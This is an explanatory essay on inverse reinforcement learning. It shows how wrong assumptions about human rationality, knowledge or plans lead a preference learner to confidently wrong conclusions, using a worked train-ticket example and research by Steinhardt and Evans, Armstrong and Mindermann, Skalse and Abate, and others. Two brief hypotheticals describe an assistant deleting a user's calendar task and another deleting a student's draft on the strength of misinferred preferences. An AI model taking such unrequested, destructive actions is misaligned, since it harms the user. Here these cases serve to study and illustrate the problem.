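A wrong assumption about how people behave is harder to find than a bias inherited from a base model, because every learner that shares the assumption makes the same mistake. The error can also persist no matter how much feedback the learners receive.

The prior may give the truth a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it. The simple model of moral judgments had this problem because none of its weights could represent who was jaywalking.

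The behavioural model may also be wrong. In that case, the learner's hypotheses include the true reward function, but the learner misinterprets the evidence and ends up rejecting that function.

Finally, several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, which statisticians call non-identifiability. If the prior makes one of them twice as likely as another, it will still be twice as likely after a million observations. The narrow prior in the train example was worth 16 answers, but no number of observations can replace a prior that favours one of several indistinguishable reward functions.

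### Surer of the wrong answer

Suppose the train program starts with a probability of one half on each of two values for a traveller's hour, $10 and $30. Every day the traveller can take a slow train or pay $20 more for one that is an hour faster. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards in tens of dollars as before, someone who values an hour at $30 takes the fast train on 73% of days, and someone who values it at $10 takes it on 27%. This traveller values an hour at $30, but the fast train is sold out on a random half of days, so the traveller takes it on only 37% of days. The program's data include which train the traveller took but not whether the fast train was sold out.

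Each fast trip multiplies the odds in favour of $30 by 2.7, and each slow trip divides them by 2.7. Since there are more slow trips than fast ones, the odds drift the wrong way:

typical odds of $10 against $30 after n trips = exp(0.27 × n)

The odds in favour of the wrong answer are typically about 15 to 1 after 10 trips, over 200 to 1 after 20, and about 700,000 to 1 after 50. A good prior would only delay the error. If the program had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, 17 trips would typically have brought them down to even.

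Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the data. Here the divergence is 0.02 for $10 and 0.29 for $30, and the difference of 0.27 is the rate in the formula above. The posterior therefore settles on the hypothesis that predicts the trips best, even if that hypothesis has the wrong value for an hour.

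Letting the program consider every possible value of an hour doesn't fix the problem. With enough trips, it settles on these values:

| Days without seats on the fast train | Trips on the fast train | Inferred value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | $30.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | $29.60 |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | $26.50 |
| 1 in 2 | 37% | $14.50 |

In the last row, the program's 95% margin of error is about $4 after 100 trips and 40 cents after 10,000. The estimate becomes very precise but remains less than half the true value.

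### False preferences from ordinary behaviour

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can be wrong about a person's available actions, information or long-term plans. The full train example involves a mistake about available actions. When the learner wrongly believes that someone could have done something, it infers that they didn't do it because they didn't want to. A learner that watches video also has to decide what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about the pilot's values. But if software labels the blow as an ordinary action, the learner will treat it as evidence of those values.

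A learner can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone might take a drug that is widely known not to work, perhaps because they believe in it, picked up the wrong pill, or like its side effects. Each explanation implies different preferences. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting may also infer that someone who often resets their passwords enjoys doing so.

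Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if errors about how the plan works make it mispredict even two days, it does worse than the false model. Records of behaviour are also often incomplete. A person's online history may show months of reading course notes but not the exam they passed or the internship they got because of it.

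The essay also gives an example in which a learner becomes confident in a false conclusion about someone's preferences. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of -1, finishing gives her a reward of R, and finishing later brings very slightly less. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do even with tasks they care about. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on her choices, using a softmax model that could also learn how randomly she acted. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean the task wasn't worth her effort. An assistant that removed the task from her calendar at that point would have been acting on a false conclusion.

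When Alice finished on the last day, the estimate of R returned almost to where it had started. The model could explain the whole sequence only if her choices were highly random, and random choices give little evidence of what someone wants.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

One way to address these mistakes is to infer a person's preferences and irrationality together. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never separate the two.

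Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour p(R), but they assume it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even with this information, every reward function fits the behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the same behaviour.

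For a traveller who always takes the slow train, the candidates include these:

- The traveller wants to save money and plans sensibly.
- The traveller wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- At every moment, the traveller wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- The traveller wants to waste money and always chooses the worst option for that purpose.

A wrong choice can lead to a very large loss. Whatever policy a machine chooses for the traveller, it cannot rule out a reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

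Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to choose among many that fit, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward function, so the shortest pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to that program turns it into one of the absurd pairs, such as the traveller who wants nothing, so the absurd pairs are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so a simplicity prior doesn't even distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

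The sensible explanation is probably longer, although this part of the argument is a conjecture. It has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments, so a program for the sensible explanation would have to specify whose view it uses. The formal results also have a loophole. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

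### Assumptions that could separate them

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Such an assumption might concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. It is a structured prior over both preferences and planning. Asking people what they want still requires a normative assumption, because answers are behaviour too, and treating them as sincere and well informed assumes something about how people answer.

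The softmax model is itself a strong normative assumption. A weaker one might still rule out the absurd explanations, so that the rest can be learned from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two candidates. Both require that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks, and the other that the person plans almost optimally.

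When the rewards for some tasks are known, the method first trains a neural network to reproduce how the person plans in those tasks. It then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward function until the network's plan matches what the person did. When no rewards are known, the method pushes the network towards optimal planning, and trains the network and learns the rewards at the same time. The demonstrators were simulated people moving around a grid. Some gave in to nearby rewards, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping into a penalty.

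Learning a person's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that only approximates it, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than a flexible planner that could represent the bias. The loss is partly due to the network, whose design dates from 2016, and Shah and colleagues expect their methods to improve as such networks do. They conclude that for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

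The built-in knowledge must be about the bias the person actually has, though. In one example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite writing late into the night. A learner that attributes the late nights to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

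When the learner does know the type of bias, it can infer rewards more accurately from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), which attributes the finding to *Human irrationality* (2021). *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

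### Which errors are harmless

Since no model of people will be exactly right, it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the standard behavioural models, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards of success. Under the weaker one, the learned reward function must recommend the same best behaviour as the true one. Under the stricter one, it must rank all possible policies in the same order. These are the results for the softmax model:

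| What the learner gets wrong | Best behaviour guaranteed | Full ranking guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| How consistently the person chooses | Yes | Yes |
| Other choice probabilities, if the best action is still the most likely | Yes | No |
| How much the person discounts future rewards | No | No |
| How actions affect the environment | No | No |

Using the wrong value for c, the person's consistency in the softmax, only rescales the inferred reward function, which does not change any ranking. The condition in the second row allows for many human quirks, such as being careful in some situations and careless in others. Formally, the person must also take every action with positive probability, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many reasonable learning algorithms should work without this requirement.

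The other standard models tolerate less error, and the one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. The maximum causal entropy model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, guarantees the full ranking only if the error is in the size of the bonus.

The train example shows how limited the weaker guarantee is. When the fast train is full one day in ten, the traveller still takes it on most days, so the program correctly infers that the fast train is the better choice at $20 extra. But it estimates that the hour is worth $26.50 to the traveller. If the price difference rises to $28, the program will book the slow train even though the traveller would gladly pay the difference. The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount rate or the effects of actions later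 change, none of the standard models can guarantee that the learner will identify the best behaviour, even when the model of the person is correct.

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward function far from the true one even when the assumed discount rate is nearly correct. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed this, contrary to their earlier expectation, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies identically, to 1, when the two rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For any error in the discount rate, however small, there are true reward functions for which the inferred one can be at least that far off. The same holds for errors about how actions affect the environment.

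Suppose a person is indifferent between 1,000 units of reward now and 1,053 in a year, which fits a discount factor of 0.95. A learner that assumes 0.94 values the later reward at 990, so it has to infer about 10 units of reward for waiting to explain the indifference. If the person's other choices involve one or two units each, this false reward outweighs the reward at stake in any of them. With 100,000 units at stake, the same error in the discount factor produces a false reward of about 1,000. An error about probabilities has a similar effect. If someone is indifferent between declining a bet and taking an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 units, a learner that puts the chance of winning at 49% has to infer 20 units of reward for gambling.

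The 2024 paper also proves that in any behavioural model where behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite preferences. Someone with very weak preferences acts almost at random, and so does someone with the opposite weak preferences. Confusing the two does little harm if the preferences really are weak, but someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave the same way.

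These are all worst-case results over every possible reward function. A prior that excludes functions with huge cancelling terms could avoid some of these worst cases. In an extreme case, if the learner knows that only one particular event carries reward, the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. But if the prior excludes the true reward function, it will cause an error that no data can correct.

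### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They too have a worst-case result. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. Their proof needs a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data set, which is unlikely in practice. Under two further conditions, they prove that

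average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/k) × average divergence between the person and the model

A more accurate model of people therefore makes the learner more accurate, or at least improves its guarantee. The divergence counts only the situations that the person encounters, so the model's mistakes about other situations do no harm.

The first condition is that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best. The second, called strong log-concavity, concerns how the probability of an action changes with the reward parameters, and k measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. Many natural models satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

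The train example breaks the second condition when the fast train is full half the time. The chance of a slow trip then never falls below one half, however much the traveller values an hour, and strong log-concavity doesn't allow the probability to level off. The error still shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It is $15.50 when the fast train is full on 1 day in 2, $3.50 when it is full on 1 day in 10, and about 40 cents when it is full on 1 day in 100.

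For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount factor and the learner's. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because huge cancelling terms would raise the largest reward and with it the bound. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it comes to about 11. A model could satisfy that while giving a person's invariable choice a probability of only one in 67,000.

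Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than this number. In small grids, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping, and small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model got closer to the players' behaviour.

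But in each of these tests, the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function, and that reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The favourable result is therefore most relevant when a structured prior has reduced the problem to a few unknowns. It is weak evidence that a large neural network learning a reward for every situation would do as well.

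### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by asking people to compare short clips from a driving game. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which people prefer the clip that collects more reward:

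P(A preferred to B) = logistic(reward collected in A − reward collected in B)

The regret model assumes instead that people judge the quality of the decisions:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

In a game without chance, the regret of a clip is the best final score possible at its start minus the best final score still possible at its end. Suppose that in one clip the car makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, while in the other it makes three moves straight towards the destination and collects none. The car is 2 points ahead at the end of the first clip, but it can still finish the game 4 points ahead from the end of the second. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

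All participants first learned the rules and rewards of the game. Some then saw the relevant totals next to each clip. Others learned to calculate these totals and practised with corrections, then either stayed with the same game or switched to a new one set in space. For the last group, only the question changed. "Which path do you prefer?" became a question about which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage the partial-return model, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage the regret model. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model with its random noise removed.

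| Method | Model encouraged | People, influenced / control | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the totals | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Showing the totals | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
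| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Showing the totals worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Training worked in the same game, but in the new game it didn't change the answers of people trained on regret. They reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return, which may be why. Changing the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question about decision-making lowered the match with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%, but not significantly.

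Better-fitting answers usually led to better reward functions, meaning that a car trained on them drove almost optimally more often. The exception was training on partial return in the same game, where the comparisons couldn't uniquely identify the reward function. Adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two clips with the same number of moves has the higher total, but it does change whether the car should finish quickly or keep driving. Adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early made near-optimal driving more common.

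Training people to answer by a rule may change what their answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check the learned reward function because they had taught participants the true one. When the true reward function is unknown, nobody can tell whether training has removed a misunderstanding or replaced people's judgment with the designer's.

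Their own survey gives the objection some support. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants trained in the same game rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 on average, and with the partial-return rule at 4.2. Many people using the partial-return rule were therefore calling a path better by a rule they didn't fully accept. This is harmless if the learner treats their answers as reports of points collected so far, but not if someone later uses them as evidence of which path people wanted the car to take. Asking about immediate outcomes is less open to the objection, because the wording makes clear what is being measured.

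### Detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to test whether the model fits. The control groups in the driving experiments allow such a test because nobody had tried to influence their answers. In all four experiments in the table, the regret model matched these answers better than the partial-return model, by 7 to 15 percentage points. A developer could therefore have learned from ordinary comparison data that the partial-return model, which is the usual choice, fits worse. However, the test can only compare the models being considered, and it requires knowing the rewards.

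A model can fit the data well and still be wrong. When the train program can infer any value of an hour, $14.50 predicts the observed 37% exactly, so more trips at the same prices will never reveal the error, but trips at different prices would. If both trains cost the same, the program would predict that the traveller takes the fast one 81% of the time, but the real figure would be 48%, because the fast train is full half the time. Testing a model under new conditions is therefore more informative than testing it on more of the same data. But no such test can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, which fit behaviour perfectly under all conditions.

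A model can also be accurate overall but wrong about the behaviour that matters for inferring the reward. In the example with the boring task, the false model is wrong only on the day that reveals the goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and focusing on getting those right. They also warn that a model with a truer mechanism may not predict better. In language modelling, simple models that treated text as a chain of words long predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory favours the trees.

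If a model doesn't fit, the learner can consider more hypotheses. Steinhardt and Evans let their learner consider that Alice might discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Someone who does this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With this hypothesis included, the learner never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task. One suitable addition can therefore prevent a confident mistake, but Steinhardt and Evans knew which one to add. The results of Shah and colleagues show that it is much harder to have the learner discover the bias.

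Adding hypotheses also requires data that can distinguish them. The train program could include the share of days without seats as a second unknown. At a single price, a high value of time with seats on few days would predict the same trips as a lower value with seats on most days, so only the prior would separate them. Trips at two different prices would determine both unknowns. Combining several kinds of feedback can help for the same reason. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that comparisons based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. They propose collecting both kinds, but have not tested the combination.

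The remaining option, which has weaker evidence, is to lower the learner's confidence when no hypothesis fits. The softmax model of Alice did this by raising its estimate of her randomness, but only on the last day. Until then, her waiting looked like the consistent behaviour of someone who didn't care.

In the version of the train program with only two hypotheses, a warning can come too late. After 20 trips, the program typically gives odds of more than 200 to 1 in favour of $10. That hypothesis predicts 27% fast trips, and the observed 37% is only about one standard error away, so nothing looks wrong. The mismatch doesn't reach four standard errors until about 340 trips. Designers can make the program's confidence grow more slowly, for example by counting each trip as a tenth of an observation. It would then need 200 trips instead of 20 to become equally confident, but it would still settle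 on $10. The delay helps only if the program uses it to look for the cause of the mismatch, for instance by asking the traveller why they took the slow train.
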